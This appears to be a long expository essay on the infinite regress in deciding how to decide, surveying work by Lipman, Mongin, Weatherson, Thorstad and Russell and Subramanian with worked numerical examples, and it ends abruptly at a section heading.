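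Now suppose the agent must pay for the whole computation in advance, so that giving up partway saves nothing. Learning the computation's cost beforehand is worth at most $4, but the agent may not know that an estimate of it costs $1. If the estimate is equally likely to cost $1 or $9, its expected cost is $5, so the agent should not buy it without knowing the price. Finding out the price first is worth up to $1.50, because the agent can then buy the estimate only if it costs $1. But the agent would then need to know what it costs to find out the price.

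The sums at stake in this example shrink from $10 to $4 to $1.50. They cannot grow, because learning what a computation costs cannot be worth more than the computation itself. But they may shrink very slowly, and the cost of thinking may not fall with them.

Lipman gives more practical examples of how the list of options grows. An agent that is unsure whether its calculator can handle the problem might buy a book of algorithms or learn a new programming language, and would then have to choose between these. The modeller could avoid all this by simply stipulating how the agent behaves, but Lipman points out that this invites the complaint that the stipulation is arbitrary. (His own solution is a proof that a long enough series reaches a point where another level adds nothing.)

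### Is the new problem really harder?

The repair often gives the agent a harder problem than the one it could not solve. To calculate which procedure is best, the agent would have to know how well each one does, and working that out may require the answer to the original problem. For example, a hiker can't tell how far a packing rule falls short of the best load without knowing the value of that load. Icard cites research showing that finding the best procedure for an agent with limited resources is often as hard as the task itself.

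But it isn't always true. Working out that the $1 estimate is worth buying takes a few lines of arithmetic, far less work than extracting 10,000 digits of a square root by hand. It is easy because the agent in the model is given the 0.1, the $2 and the $30 and doesn't have to work them out.

One complaint in both cases is that the repair moves logical omniscience up a level. The best procedure follows from what the agent knows about its procedures and their costs, just as the best action followed from what it knew about its actions. An agent with Type II rationality may not know which action is best, but the modeller still assumes that it knows which procedure is best.

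In 1996 the economist John Conlisk put the series into rough notation, with P for the original problem and F for the operation of adding to a problem the cost of solving it. Applying F to P gives F(P), but solving F(P) has a cost too, which leads to F(F(P)), and so on. Conlisk thought that the problems a few levels up were too convoluted to matter. Weatherson objects that a problem can be convoluted to state and still have serious consequences. He adds that F(F(P)) may be harder than P, so there is no obvious motive for stopping there.

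Weatherson also describes how economists have used the regress, usually in a sentence or two, to support opposite conclusions. Until about the time of Conlisk's article, they tended to cite it as a reason to leave thinking costs out of their models. More recently, writers such as Gerd Gigerenzer and Reinhard Selten have argued that thinking costs are real and that optimisation cannot handle them consistently, so researchers should study experimentally how people cope with them.

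### Rules for choosing rules

Mongin and Bernard Walliser examined the series in more detail in 1988, and Mongin gave a simple version of their model in 2000. In that version, a firm observes a state e, such as the wage rate, and makes a decision d, such as how many workers to hire. There are finitely many states and decisions, and U(e, d) is the firm's profit before subtracting the cost of thinking.

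A *first-level rule* r₁ assigns a decision to every state. Call the optimal one R₁. In each state it picks the most profitable decision:

U(e, R₁(e)) = the maximum of U(e, d) over all decisions d.

Using a rule costs money. In Mongin's story the firm employs programmers to work out its best level of production, and pays them the same wage as its other workers. Let C₁(e, r₁) be the cost of using rule r₁ in state e. The firm now has to choose a rule as well as a decision, so it needs a *second-level rule*, which assigns a first-level rule to every state. The optimal one, R₂, picks the first-level rule r₁ that maximises

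U(e, r₁(e)) − C₁(e, r₁).

Using a second-level rule has a cost, C₂, which the firm takes into account only when it chooses a third-level rule, and so on. The calculation at each level leaves out the cost of making that calculation.

Mongin says the series converges if, from some level on, going up another level leads back to the same choice. For the rules, this means that, from some n on, Rₙ₊₁ picks Rₙ in state e.

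Mongin then assumes that, other things being equal, a rule costs more if it has more distinct outputs. For example, "always hire five" costs less to use than "hire five if the wage is low and two if it is high". He proves that, under this assumption, either R₁ is constant, meaning it gives the same decision in every state, or the series does not converge in any state.

The proof needs "other things equal" to mean that rules with equally many outputs cost the same. Suppose also that each state has only one best decision. Once the firm knows that the state is e, it gains nothing from what a first-level rule would do in other states. The cheapest way to get the decision R₁(e) is therefore a constant rule that always gives that decision, and R₂ picks this rule in state e. If R₁ is not constant, R₂ has picked a different rule.

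R₁ also gives different decisions in at least two states, so R₂ picks different constant rules in those states and is not constant either. The same argument therefore applies one level up, where R₃ picks a constant second-level rule instead of R₂, and at every later level. But if R₁ is constant, R₂ picks R₁ in every state and the series settles at once.

An example with two wage rates shows what keeps changing. The table gives the firm's profit before thinking costs.

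| Wage | Hire five | Hire two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | $100 | $70 |
| High | $20 | $40 |

R₁ is to hire five workers when the wage is low and two when it is high. Suppose a constant rule costs $1 to use and a rule with two outputs costs $16. When the wage is low, R₁ leaves the firm with $84 and "always hire five" leaves it with $99. When the wage is high, R₁ leaves it with $24 and "always hire two" leaves it with $39. So R₂ picks "always hire five" at the low wage and "always hire two" at the high wage. The firm has changed its rule, but it still hires five workers when the wage is low and two when it is high. The rule changes again at every later level, without ever changing how many workers the firm hires at each wage.

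This makes the result matter much less to anyone who cares about what the firm does. It also shows a problem with how costs are counted. "Always hire five" is a good rule at the low wage only because the firm has already used the wage to pick it. Responding to the wage was part of the first-level rule and is now part of the second-level rule, where its cost does not yet count. That cost counts at the third level, but the firm avoids it there by moving the response up again.

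Suppose the firm actually has to pay the $16 at some level, and the two wages are equally likely. Responding to the wage then earns $70 on average, or $54 after its cost, while always hiring five earns $60, or $59 after its cost. The firm would do better to ignore the wage, but it responds to it at every level of the series.

The act can change if rules with the same number of outputs have different costs. Suppose "always hire two" is the firm's old routine and costs nothing, while "always hire five" needs $35 of new planning and any rule with two outputs costs $40. At the low wage, the old routine now leaves $70 and "always hire five" leaves $65. At the high wage, the old routine is also best. R₂ therefore picks "always hire two" in both states, and the firm hires three fewer workers at the low wage than it would under R₁.

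But R₂ is now constant, so the series settles there if equally varied second-level rules cost the same. That assumption alone is not enough for Mongin's result, because more varied first-level rules still cost more than less varied ones. Mongin warns that the conclusions are sensitive to the assumptions, and the regress would be completely different if the wage did not affect costs at every level.

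### Endless series that do no harm

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a regress of this kind in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), before economists took it up. He argued against the view that an action is intelligent only if an intelligent act of planning comes before it. Planning can also be shrewd or silly, so on this view it would need an earlier act of planning how to plan, and so on. Ryle concluded that the view was absurd because the regress is infinite.

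Mongin replies that an infinite regress is not enough to refute a theory. Game theorists often assume that the players have *common knowledge* of the rules, meaning that each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, knows that the others know that everyone knows them, and so on without end. In general, no finite number of these levels amounts to common knowledge, but common knowledge has equivalent definitions that do not mention infinity. If someone reads the rules aloud while the players can all see one another listening, this cannot happen without everyone knowing that it is happening, and all the levels follow from that fact.

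The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares two series with the same structure. Every natural number has a successor, so there are infinitely many natural numbers, and few people find this worrying. If every event is caused by an earlier one, there are also infinitely many events. This is harder to accept, because we have good evidence that the past is finite and some reason to think that changes cannot happen in arbitrarily short times. So whether a regress is vicious can depend on what else we know about the things in the series.

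The regress of decision procedures is like the series of causes if the agent must finish choosing a procedure before using it. The agent would then have no first step to take and would never act. But if the levels are only a modeller's descriptions of the agent, they take up none of the agent's time. Lipman understands his own series in this second way. The modeller, not the agent, goes through the levels to find the right description of the agent's options.

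Even a harmless series of descriptions may fail as an explanation. Saying that a choice is rational because the agent used a rationally chosen procedure explains little, since it relies on the idea of rational choice that it was meant to explain. Explaining the choice of that procedure by another rationally chosen procedure relies on the same idea again.

### Can a defender of optimisation ignore the regress?

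Mongin objects that optimisation can lack *reflective coherence*. A principle is reflectively coherent in a particular case if it leads to the same conclusion whether the agent applies it only to the circumstances or also to its own use of the principle. Mongin considers three replies from people who think optimising is always rational.

Some deny that this test is relevant. Mongin accepts that the test may not matter to an economist who only wants accurate predictions. But he is asking whether optimising is rational, and he thinks people should check any principle of action against the way they carry it out. For example, someone who promotes tolerance by killing the intolerant would fail this check.

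The wage example makes it less clear that optimisation fails, because the firm hires the same number of workers at every level and only the rule behind its decision changes. If Mongin's complaint is about the firm's conduct, he would need to explain why the change of rule matters.

Others say that people can reason only a few levels up, and that beyond some point they cannot even define the costs, so nobody can decide whether optimisation is coherent. Mongin answers that someone could go through infinitely many stages in a finite time if each were short enough. This answer is unconvincing because brains and ordinary computers need some minimum time for each step.

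His better answer is about the economist. Suppose shoppers optimise only up to the third level. They ignore costs at the fourth, so by the economist's own standard they may not be optimising. If the economist says that they optimise at the higher levels without being aware of it, the economist needs to define costs for all those levels and show that the series settles. Treating the whole model as an "as if" description frees the shoppers from the regress, but the economist still faces it.

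This is a good reply to an economist who claims that people optimise at every level. It is less effective against one who claims only that shoppers behave as if they had solved F(P), and who tests that claim against their purchases. That economist can stop at F(P), just as others stop at P, because the predictions are good enough. But "optimal" then means only optimal for the problem the economist wrote down, and the idea of optimising does not explain why the economist should choose that problem.

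The remaining reply is that every decision principle leads to a regress, so the regress is no reason to prefer another principle to optimisation. Mongin points out that this would leave optimisation as unjustified as its rivals. He also denies that all principles do equally badly. A firm could optimise up to some level and then, at every higher level, keep the rule it already has. This series settles by construction, though Mongin admits that the firm may be grossly inefficient.

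A firm that hires two workers out of habit, and never reconsiders, is just as stable. A lack of reflective coherence can therefore count against a principle, but coherence alone is little reason to adopt one. Mongin says that his argument works if the burden of proof is on those who think optimising is rational, and he does not claim to have proved that optimising is irrational.

### Where economic models stop

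Lipman observed in 1999 that most models of bounded rationality assume the agent deals with its limitations optimally. These models count the effort of thinking about a problem but not the effort of choosing how to think about it.

*Rational inattention*, which the economist Christopher Sims developed in the late 1990s and early 2000s, is a leading example. The agent can learn about the state before it acts, but pays for each *bit* of information. One bit is the amount it gets from learning how a fair coin landed. Learning for certain whether something with a probability of 0.1 is true provides about 0.47 bits on average. At $10 a bit, the agent in front of the blackboard could learn whether the digit is 1 for about $4.70, and would gain $10 by doing so. It could do slightly better with a cheaper signal that is occasionally wrong. The model assumes that the agent finds the best of all possible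 signals and pays nothing for the search.

The price also doesn't depend on how hard the computation is. At a given price per bit, an agent that thinks all ten digits equally likely would pay the same to learn the 10,000th digit of √2, the trillionth digit, or the roll of a ten-sided die. This makes sense if the agent only has to read the digit off a screen, but not if it has to calculate it.

In *Economic Agents as Imperfect Problem Solvers*, Ilut and Valchev address the effort of calculation more directly. In an early version with the same title, Valchev and Ilut (2017) distinguish their model from those in which people cannot see the state properly. Their agents can observe everything relevant, such as their wealth and income, but working out what to do still takes effort. The agents do not know the optimal policy, the function that gives the best action in each state, and they learn about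 it by reasoning.

In a simple model, a household is unsure how much to save, and the variance of its error, v, measures its uncertainty. Mistakes cost it w × v on average. Reasoning can reduce the variance from v₀ to v, at a cost of k × ln(v₀/v). The total cost, w × v + k × ln(v₀/v), is lowest when v = k/w. The household should therefore reason until its variance falls to k/w, or not at all if v₀ is already below that.

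If w is $1 and k is $4, the household stops reasoning once the variance falls to 4. In a familiar situation, where earlier reasoning has left a variance of 3, it acts without reasoning further. In an unusual one, where the variance is 20, it spends about $6.44 on reasoning and reduces the expected cost of its mistakes by $16. Ilut and Valchev find the same pattern in their much richer model, where people reason less in usual states and more in unusual ones. They also find "learning traps", in which households stay in familiar situations and act on past experience instead of working out the best policy.

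In this simple version, choosing how much to think is easier than solving the savings problem itself. The choice takes one division, whereas finding the best savings policy may take a professional economist a lot of computing. But the household can do that division only if it knows k, w and its own uncertainty. The model does not count the effort of estimating that uncertainty, and a household that gets the estimate wrong will stop reasoning too early or too late.

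## Can the regress be stopped?

In Ilut and Valchev's model, thinking about savings takes the household effort, but working out how much thinking to do takes none. A modeller who wants to account for all the effort has to keep adding levels of reasoning about how much to think. Lipman proved in 1991 that this series can reach a point where further levels add nothing, although it may have to continue past every finite level. Philosophers have mostly let the agent stop much sooner and tried to explain why stopping there is reasonable.

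### Lipman's series

The series starts with the agent's actions, such as taking the $100 or the box. The agent is unsure what the box holds, so Lipman gives it a set of states it treats as possible, some of them logically inconsistent. In some states the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1, and in others it isn't. The agent also has a "gut-level" opinion of how good each action is in each state.

A computation produces an output, such as a string of 0s and 1s, which can depend on the state. Once the agent sees the output, it can rule out every state that would have produced a different one. A decision procedure begins with either an action or a computation. If it begins with a computation, it specifies what to do after each possible output, which may be to act or to compute again. A procedure can therefore be as short as "Take the box", or it can compute forever.

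The longer procedures are new options, and the agent can be unsure about them too. The modeller adds states to represent this uncertainty. These states give the agent new things to investigate, and so new procedures for investigating them.

| Level | New options | New uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Take the money, or take the box | Is the digit 1? |
| 1 | Compute the digit, then choose | Does computing cost $2 or $30? |
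| 2 | Estimate that cost, then decide whether to compute | Does the estimate cost $1 or $9? |
| 3 | Find out the price of the estimate first | What does finding out the price cost? |

Every level keeps the options from the levels below. The agent's opinion of those options stays the same, because the modeller adds the new options and the agent has learned nothing.

Let U(O) be the agent's uncertainty about a set of options O, and let D(U) be all the options that an agent with uncertainty U has, including every way of reducing it. A *fixed point* is a set of options for which

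O = D(U(O)).

At a fixed point, the model includes all the agent's uncertainty about its options, and every way of reducing that uncertainty is already one of the options. The wheat farmers' expectation of 60 was a fixed point in the same sense, because expecting 60 produced a price of 60.

Some fixed points are trivial because the agent is omniscient and has no uncertainty to reduce, or can't compute and so has no way to reduce it. Lipman wanted a fixed point for an agent that is uncertain and can reduce its uncertainty by computing.

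### Why the finite levels can fall short

Suppose the modeller combines all the finite levels. Each option first appeared at some finite level, so the combined model already includes the agent's uncertainty about it. But the model omits some procedures. For example, the agent could find out how much effort computing the digit takes, then how much effort that estimate takes, then how much effort finding that out takes, and so on up the levels until it reaches an amount it likes. This procedure has no highest level, so it does not appear at any finite level, although each of its steps does.

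Limiting the number of steps does not always help. A single computation might output any whole number, and the agent could then investigate level 5 if the output is 5, level 6 if it is 6, and so on. This procedure takes only two steps but has no highest level either. The finite levels are enough if every computation has finitely many possible outputs and draws on finitely many levels, and every procedure has a limit on its number of steps. Each procedure then involves only finitely many levels, so it has a highest one.

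Lipman accepts a limit on the number of steps for an agent with a deadline, but otherwise finds it artificial, because there should usually be time for one more computation. Still, every real brain or computer has finite memory and eventually stops. For such agents, the finite levels together already seem to be a fixed point, and the longer series matters mainly to theorists who want a result without these limits.

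Game theorists study a similar series, in which each player has beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that this series needs only the finite levels. Lipman explains why his series is different. In the players' series, the probability of an event that involves every level is the limit of the probabilities of its cut-off versions, so the finite levels determine it. A modeller can also cut off an endless procedure by having the agent take the $100 after n steps, but the agent's opinion of the endless procedure need not be the limit of its opinions of the shorter ones. The agent may like all the shorter ones because they end with $100, and dislike the endless one because it never pays.

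### Continuing past the finite levels

Mathematicians can continue a count after all the finite numbers. The next position is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and after all of those comes ω + ω. A series that continues this way is *transfinite*. Lipman puts all the finite levels together at ω. At ω + 1 he adds the procedures that range over all of them, along with the agent's uncertainty about those procedures.

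Making the series longer is not enough by itself. At ω + ω the same gap appears, because the agent could investigate level ω + 1, then ω + 2, and so on without a highest level. The gap depends on whether a list of levels with one entry for each whole number can climb to the end of the series. Such a list can climb to ω or ω + ω, but not to ω₁, the first position with uncountably many positions before it. If every entry in the list is below ω₁, then all the entries are below some single position that is itself below ω₁.

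Suppose the agent writes its outputs as finite strings of letters. It then has only countably many possible outputs, so a procedure uses at most countably many computations, however much it branches. If each computation also draws on at most countably many levels, some level before ω₁ is above every level the procedure involves. The procedure therefore appears before ω₁, so nothing is left to add at ω₁. An agent with a larger stock of outputs would need a longer series of levels, but in set theory a long enough series always exists.

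The proof also needs a limit on how much a single computation can reveal. If one computation could answer any yes-or-no question about the state, there would always be more questions than states. Three states, for example, give eight questions, one for each set of states in which the answer is "yes". Georg Cantor proved that any collection, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. Each question would give the agent at least one new procedure, so Lipman questions whether the states could capture everything the agent might not know about its procedures. He avoids this problem by limiting the number of levels that can affect one computation's output. The limit can be a very large infinite number, so it excludes little that a real agent might do.

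### What the fixed point leaves open

Lipman has a good answer to Savage's worry that accounting for the effort of thinking would lead to paradox. A modeller can describe an agent that is unsure about its options at every level and still assume, without contradiction, that it chooses whichever option it thinks is best.

But Lipman's proof shows that suitable options, states and opinions exist without constructing them, and it takes the agent's opinions as given. A modeller may know that the question is about √2 and that the agent owns a calculator, but cannot work out from this how likely the agent thinks a 1 is, or how much work it expects the calculation to be.

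Lipman regards the origin of these opinions as an important and difficult question, because the way a problem is laid out can affect the choice of an agent who isn't logically omniscient. He imagines a player with 45,000 strategies listed in rows. If the strategy in row 2 beats the one in row 1 whatever the opponent does, the player will probably notice and avoid row 1. If the better strategy is in row 20,000 instead, the player may never compare the two, although the game is mathematically the same.

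Even at the fixed point, the agent can never resolve all of its uncertainty, because no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that same procedure. The agent can estimate how much computation the digit will take, but to know beforehand how much computation the estimate will take, it needs a different procedure.

There may also be no option that looks best. Suppose the agent thinks that each extra check makes its choice slightly more valuable, but that checking forever is worthless. Then every procedure that stops looks worse than one that stops later. Lipman's proof does not rule out such opinions.

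Lipman removes the worry about imperfectly chosen procedures partly by redefining a good choice as the one the agent perceives as best. An agent that wrongly believes using its calculator costs $500, and so never uses it, has chosen optimally in this sense. In a rational inattention model, by contrast, the agent picks the signal that really is best given the true costs. The fixed-point theorem does not support this stronger assumption, and Lipman warns that modellers cannot assume optimal choice for just any options, states and opinions.

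The weaker assumption predicts very little without further assumptions about the agent's opinions. Whatever an agent does, a modeller can attribute opinions to it that made the action look best, as with the employer who "prefers" applicants from the start of the alphabet.

Comparing a huge set of procedures would also take effort. Lipman avoids this by treating the opinions as the agent's view before it does any thinking. The agent simply acts on how the options seem to it, without working out which is best. This ends the regress, but only by relying on a choice made without deliberation, which raises the question of why the agent could not make such a choice at a much lower level of the regress.

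### What would make it reasonable to stop?

Smith (1991), in *Deciding How to Decide*, asked whether there is a regress problem at all. People rarely get stuck in such a regress because they stop after a level or two, which is one reason to doubt that there is a problem. Lin (2014), in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, takes the problem to be explaining what makes it rational to stop there.

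Lin compares this with an older problem about beliefs. If every belief needs another belief to justify it, there seem to be three possibilities: the chain of justification goes on forever, it stops at beliefs that need no further support, or beliefs support one another as a group rather than in a chain.

Defenders of endless chains say the chains are harmless if nobody has to go through them, as with Lipman's series. Mutual support is closer to standard Bayesian theory, which, as Lin notes, may require only that an agent's preferences cohere. But coherence alone is too easy to achieve, since Mongin's firm achieves it by keeping whatever rule it already has. The remaining possibility is that the chain ends with a rule the agent follows but did not choose. Defenders of this view have to explain how a good stopping point differs from an arbitrary one.

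Philosophers disagree about whether the agent must have access to the reason why stopping is right. *Internalists* say it must, which threatens to restart the regress because the agent would have to assess that reason. *Externalists* require only that stopping is in fact right.

Weatherson gives an externalist answer. He thinks a rational agent must follow the procedure that is best when the effort of thinking is taken into account, which is the solution to Conlisk's F(P). But the agent doesn't have to work out that this procedure is best, or follow it for that reason. It only needs habits of choice that reliably match the solution. Weatherson's main premise is that every theory of rationality must include some rules that agents simply follow, because an agent that needed a further rule for following each rule could never begin.

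This does not yet explain why the agent should match the solution to F(P) rather than the solution to the original problem P. For that, Weatherson relies on a comparison with missing information. With limited information, the best an agent can do is maximise expected utility, so economists expect this of agents rather than the choice that will actually turn out best.

Conlisk imagined Martian economists who assume the opposite, that agents know every fact they could observe but cannot always compute what follows. These Martians could object that allowing for ignorance starts a regress, because the agent would also be ignorant about how best to handle its ignorance. Economists on Earth would not accept this as a reason to ignore missing information. Weatherson concludes that they should not accept the parallel argument for ignoring the effort of thinking either.

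He also describes an agent that can win a reward by saying whether a complicated sentence is a logical truth. A computer will give the answer for a small fee. The best action is to announce the right answer without paying, but an agent that tried this would succeed only by luck, so the sensible procedure is to pay the fee.

This example also shows a weakness in the externalist answer. If the sentence is a logical truth, the procedure "announce yes" wins the reward and costs nothing, so it does better than paying for the computer. To exclude it, Weatherson has to judge procedures by their long-run performance over many sentences, and somebody must then decide which sentences to include. "Announce yes" does very well over textbook exercises whose answer is nearly always "yes", and badly over a more varied set. The facts about a single choice do not settle which set is right.

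Similar proposals exist for agents that are unsure which moral or other basic principles to follow, and unsure how to handle that uncertainty. Trammell (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, the levels of uncertainty converge on a definite value for each act in any finite set. As with Lipman's series, weaker conditions are enough if the levels continue past the finite ones. *Metanormative regress* (2024) defends the externalist claim that at least one norm applies to agents whatever they believe about it. It gives this status to the principle that people should act in line with their own beliefs about what they ought to do.

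### Judging the thinking and the action separately

Herbert Simon judged the rationality of an action by the thinking that produced it. In 1976 he defined behaviour as *procedurally rational* "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, tests this idea on a traveller who needs a conference hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She books the first that qualifies. She passes over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and ends up with a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. On Simon's definition, her booking is rational if her way of searching was appropriate.

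Thorstad objects that this definition hides a distinction we need. He uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. They seem to read "$1.00 more than the ball" as "$1.00" and subtract that from $1.10.

A person has to decide when to trust a quick method like this and when to override it. Overriding it too rarely leads to mistakes and doing so too often wastes effort, so even a person with a good policy will sometimes trust a bad method. Thorstad wants to say that people who answer "10 cents" may manage their thinking well while reasoning badly about the ball. But if the quality of the higher-level decision determines whether everything below it is rational, the answer "10 cents" has to count as rational too.

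Another way to defend the traveller is to lower the standard for actions. The philosopher Michael Slote proposed that an action is right if it is good enough, even if a better one is available. Jon Elster applied a similar idea to the regress. He held that at some level an agent should stop deliberating, accept what is satisfactory, and act.

Thorstad's *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* argues against both Slote and Elster. In one of Slote's examples, a woman sells her house for a price she finds satisfactory, although she could get more with no extra delay or risk. Thorstad sees no good reason for her to turn down free money, since she could give it to charity if she didn't want it. Against Elster, he points out that an agent that acts without deliberating has no guarantee of acting even satisfactorily.

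Thorstad's own proposal, *level separation*, has three parts. First, we assess each action, each way of deliberating and each way of managing deliberation directly, so none inherits its status from another. Second, the demanding standard that the agent should do what is best still applies at every level. Third, we study how people think at least as closely as what they do. On this view, the traveller searched rationally but booked the wrong room, because the time and effort of searching count when we compare ways of searching but not when we compare rooms.

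He also considers a mother who is so busy with food, school and bills that she borrows too much and loses her home. Under level separation, the loan is irrational, but her way of dividing her attention is rational. Someone who would deny help to people who bring hardship on themselves has to decide which of these matters.

On this view, no single problem combines all the levels, so nobody has to find a fixed point. An agent faces only the levels at which it has real options, which for people may be the first few. Each of these is an ordinary decision problem, and the right choice about twelfth-order deliberation may be to do none.

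The most serious difficulty is that the traveller still has to book one room. Level separation lets us judge her search and her booking separately, but she cannot follow both verdicts, because she would have to search longer to find out that the other room was better. The demanding standard at each level also brings back the assumption of omniscience. If the best action depends on a hard calculation, a judge who calls some other action irrational is faulting the agent for not knowing the result. Thorstad could reply that he is describing how to assess agents, not advising them. That is reasonable, but it leaves open when the agent should stop.

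### Thresholds, rules of thumb and habits

Satisficing tells the agent when to stop. The employer who hires the first applicant scoring at least 70 needs no further rule once she has set the threshold. But she might have set it at 60 or 80 instead.

She could justify a threshold by calculating it. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, each extra point is worth $1 to her, and she can keep receiving new applications. If her best score so far is r, the next applicant has a (100 − r)/100 chance of beating it, and those who do beat it score (100 − r)/2 points higher on average. Reading one more application therefore gains her (100 − r)²/200 dollars on average. At r = 70 this is $4.50, so 70 is the best threshold if each application costs $4.50 to read. If it costs $2, the best threshold is 80.

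The threshold is then no longer arbitrary, but its justification depends on optimisation, which requires the employer to know her costs and the spread of scores. In Simon's original version of satisficing, the agent can instead adjust its threshold as it learns. The employer could start at 90 and lower the threshold by 5 points after every ten rejections, without knowing anything about the spread. But this leaves the choice of 5 points and ten rejections unjustified. Thorstad objects that satisficing does not end the regress, because people can, and often do, deliberate about the threshold, the order of search and the method of adjustment.

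Psychologists have tried to measure whether people who accept "good enough" do better than maximisers, who try to get the best of everything. Weatherson describes evidence that maximisers are less happy with their purchases, and that they find jobs with higher salaries but enjoy them less. He is cautious about this evidence because another way of dividing people into the two groups shows no difference. Even a reliable difference would not show that any particular maximiser would gain by settling for "good enough".

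Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study simple rules of thumb, or *heuristics*, which deliberately ignore some of the available information. They hold that a heuristic is justified by how well it performs in the environment where people use it. A simple rule sometimes predicts better than a complicated one, so stopping early can improve a prediction as well as save effort. For example, a shopkeeper with five weeks of sales figures can draw a complicated curve through every point, but the curve will follow accidents that won't recur, and a plain average may give a better forecast for week six.

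However, people have many heuristics and must pick one. Aidan Feeney raised this difficulty in the title of a short 2000 paper, where he asked whether simple heuristics lead "from one infinite regress to another". One possible answer is that people often do not deliberate about which method to use. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* cites research in which people given the bat-and-ball puzzle took longer and felt less sure than people given a similar puzzle without the trap. Such doubt can prompt people to think harder, without their needing a theory of when to do so. But many people in these experiments felt some doubt and still gave the wrong answer.

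Weatherson describes what a well-adjusted set of stopping points might look like. A shopper takes the nearest undamaged can of chickpeas, checks the date on the milk, and opens the egg carton to look for cracks. Any of these foods could be bad, but bad cans are very rare and hard to detect in the shop, whereas looking at the eggs takes a second and often reveals a problem. So the shopper acts as if all the cans are safe, but not as if all the eggs are whole. Even if a bad can and a broken egg would be equally bad, whether to check depends on how likely the check is to find a problem and how much time and effort it takes.

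The economist Miles Kimball suggested that a shopper might spend one afternoon working out how carefully to shop, then follow that plan on every later trip. Weatherson thinks the shopper could spend the afternoon better, and that it is enough to shop the way someone who had done the planning would.

A habit stops the regress with the least deliberation, because the agent never asks whether to reconsider. But an agent with a bad habit may never discover that it is bad. Suppose Mongin's firm always hires two workers, and the wage stays low. It earns $70 every week and could earn $100 with five workers. If its owner is content with at least $60, the owner has no reason to reconsider, and the firm keeps earning $30 a week less than it could.

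The firm could review its habits from time to time, but it must then decide how often. Suppose a review costs $50, and each week since the last one adds $1 to the firm's weekly losses from an outdated rule. Reviewing every T weeks then costs about 50/T + T/2 dollars a week. This cost is lowest at ten weeks, when it is $10, and it rises to $12.50 at five or twenty weeks. So if the firm picks any interval between five and twenty weeks, thinking harder about the schedule can save it at most $2.50 a week, and it has a good reason to stop if the extra thinking would cost more than that.

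The firm can use this argument without solving the next level, as long as it has a limit on what that level could be worth. The limit holds here because the losses grow slowly, but a firm that checks the law every twenty weeks could lose far more if a new rule bans its main product the week after a review. If the firm has to investigate how quickly its losses might grow, it must also decide how long to spend on the investigation.

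## Can the designer optimise instead of the agent?

Some computer scientists base their account of rationality on a division of labour between an agent and its designer. They assess the program that the agent runs instead of its separate actions and thoughts, and they leave the search for a good program to the designer. Similarly, if a firm reviews its habits every ten weeks, nobody there has to decide each morning whether a review is due. Someone who doesn't carry out the reviews could have chosen the schedule before the firm opened.

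### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe an agent as a machine M running a program l. At each moment the program receives whatever the agent perceives and may or may not produce an action. The environment keeps changing in the meantime. Let V(l, M, E) be the average utility of everything that happens when l runs on M, across a set E of possible environments weighted by their probabilities. An agent is *bounded optimal* if its program has the highest V(l, M, E) of all the programs M can run.

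This definition does not subtract a separate penalty for thinking, because delay already affects the outcome. For example, a chess computer that takes too long to choose its moves loses on time. Russell and Subramanian consider a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory that plays tournament chess against grandmasters. A program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. No program can play perfectly within the time limit. But the memory can hold only finitely many programs (their number has about 20 million digits), so at least one of them has the best average score. The machine can run that program, even though nobody knows which one it is.

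A bounded optimal agent faces no separate decision about how to deliberate, because its program already determines, at every moment, whether the machine acts or keeps computing. If it is worth estimating how hard a calculation is before starting it, the best program does so, and the time this takes counts like any other time. The program may contain several levels of such reasoning or none. Type II rationality, by contrast, does not count the time needed to choose how to think.

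Something still has to do the optimising, whether it is a designer, evolution, or a training process that adjusts a program according to its results. None of these is sure to find the best program, for the same reason that competing shops may never find the best stock. Deciding how long to spend on the design also seems to restart the regress, but the designer pays for the design only once, and the program may run millions of times. If she spends $50,000 on designing a machine that sorts 100 million letters, the design costs a twentieth of a cent per letter, so even a wasteful search for a good program can be worth it.

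Repeated use also matters because the best program for a single known situation can skip the calculation, like "announce yes" in Weatherson's example. For Lipman's box, the best program is "take the box". To get a program that calculates, the designer has to specify a range of boxes and the probability of each, and bounded optimality does not help her choose them.

### Sorting letters before the next one arrives

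Russell and Subramanian work out the best programs for a simple mail-sorting machine. It scans each letter and can run several neural networks, one after another, to read the postcode. Slower networks read more accurately. When the next letter arrives, the machine has to act on the most accurate answer it has so far, or reject the letter if it has none.

Suppose a quick network takes 2 seconds and is right 60% of the time, and a slow one takes 6 seconds and is right 90% of the time. If a new letter arrives exactly every 7 seconds, the best program runs only the slow network. A single network is also best if there is no deadline but each second of delay reduces the value of the answer by the same amount, because running the quick one first would only add delay. Now suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds.

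| Program | Answers ready after | Letters sorted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quick only | 2 s | 0.8 × 60% = 48% |
| Slow only | 6 s | 0.4 × 90% = 36% |
| Quick, then slow | 2 s and 8 s | 0.6 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 54% |

Now it helps to have a rough answer ready in case the letter comes early. More networks allow many more possible sequences, but the designer can find the best sequence by filling in a table, much as a computer solves small knapsack problems. She does this once, so the sorter never has to compare programs.

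In a simulation with forty networks, Russell and Subramanian found that the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network when six letters arrived per minute. The sequence needed no extra hardware, and its advantage grew as the arrival times became less predictable.

The designer does have to know how accurate each network is, but if she has to learn this from examples, her mistakes have a limited effect. Suppose each network she trains is within 2 percentage points of the best one with the same running time, and her accuracy estimates are within 1 point of the truth. The program she builds then falls at most 4 points short of the best. The estimation errors count twice because she may overrate the sequence she picks and underrate the one she should have picked. This proof assumes that she already knows the running times and the pattern of arrivals, and is choosing among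 fixed sequences, which are very simple programs.

### Doubling the time limit

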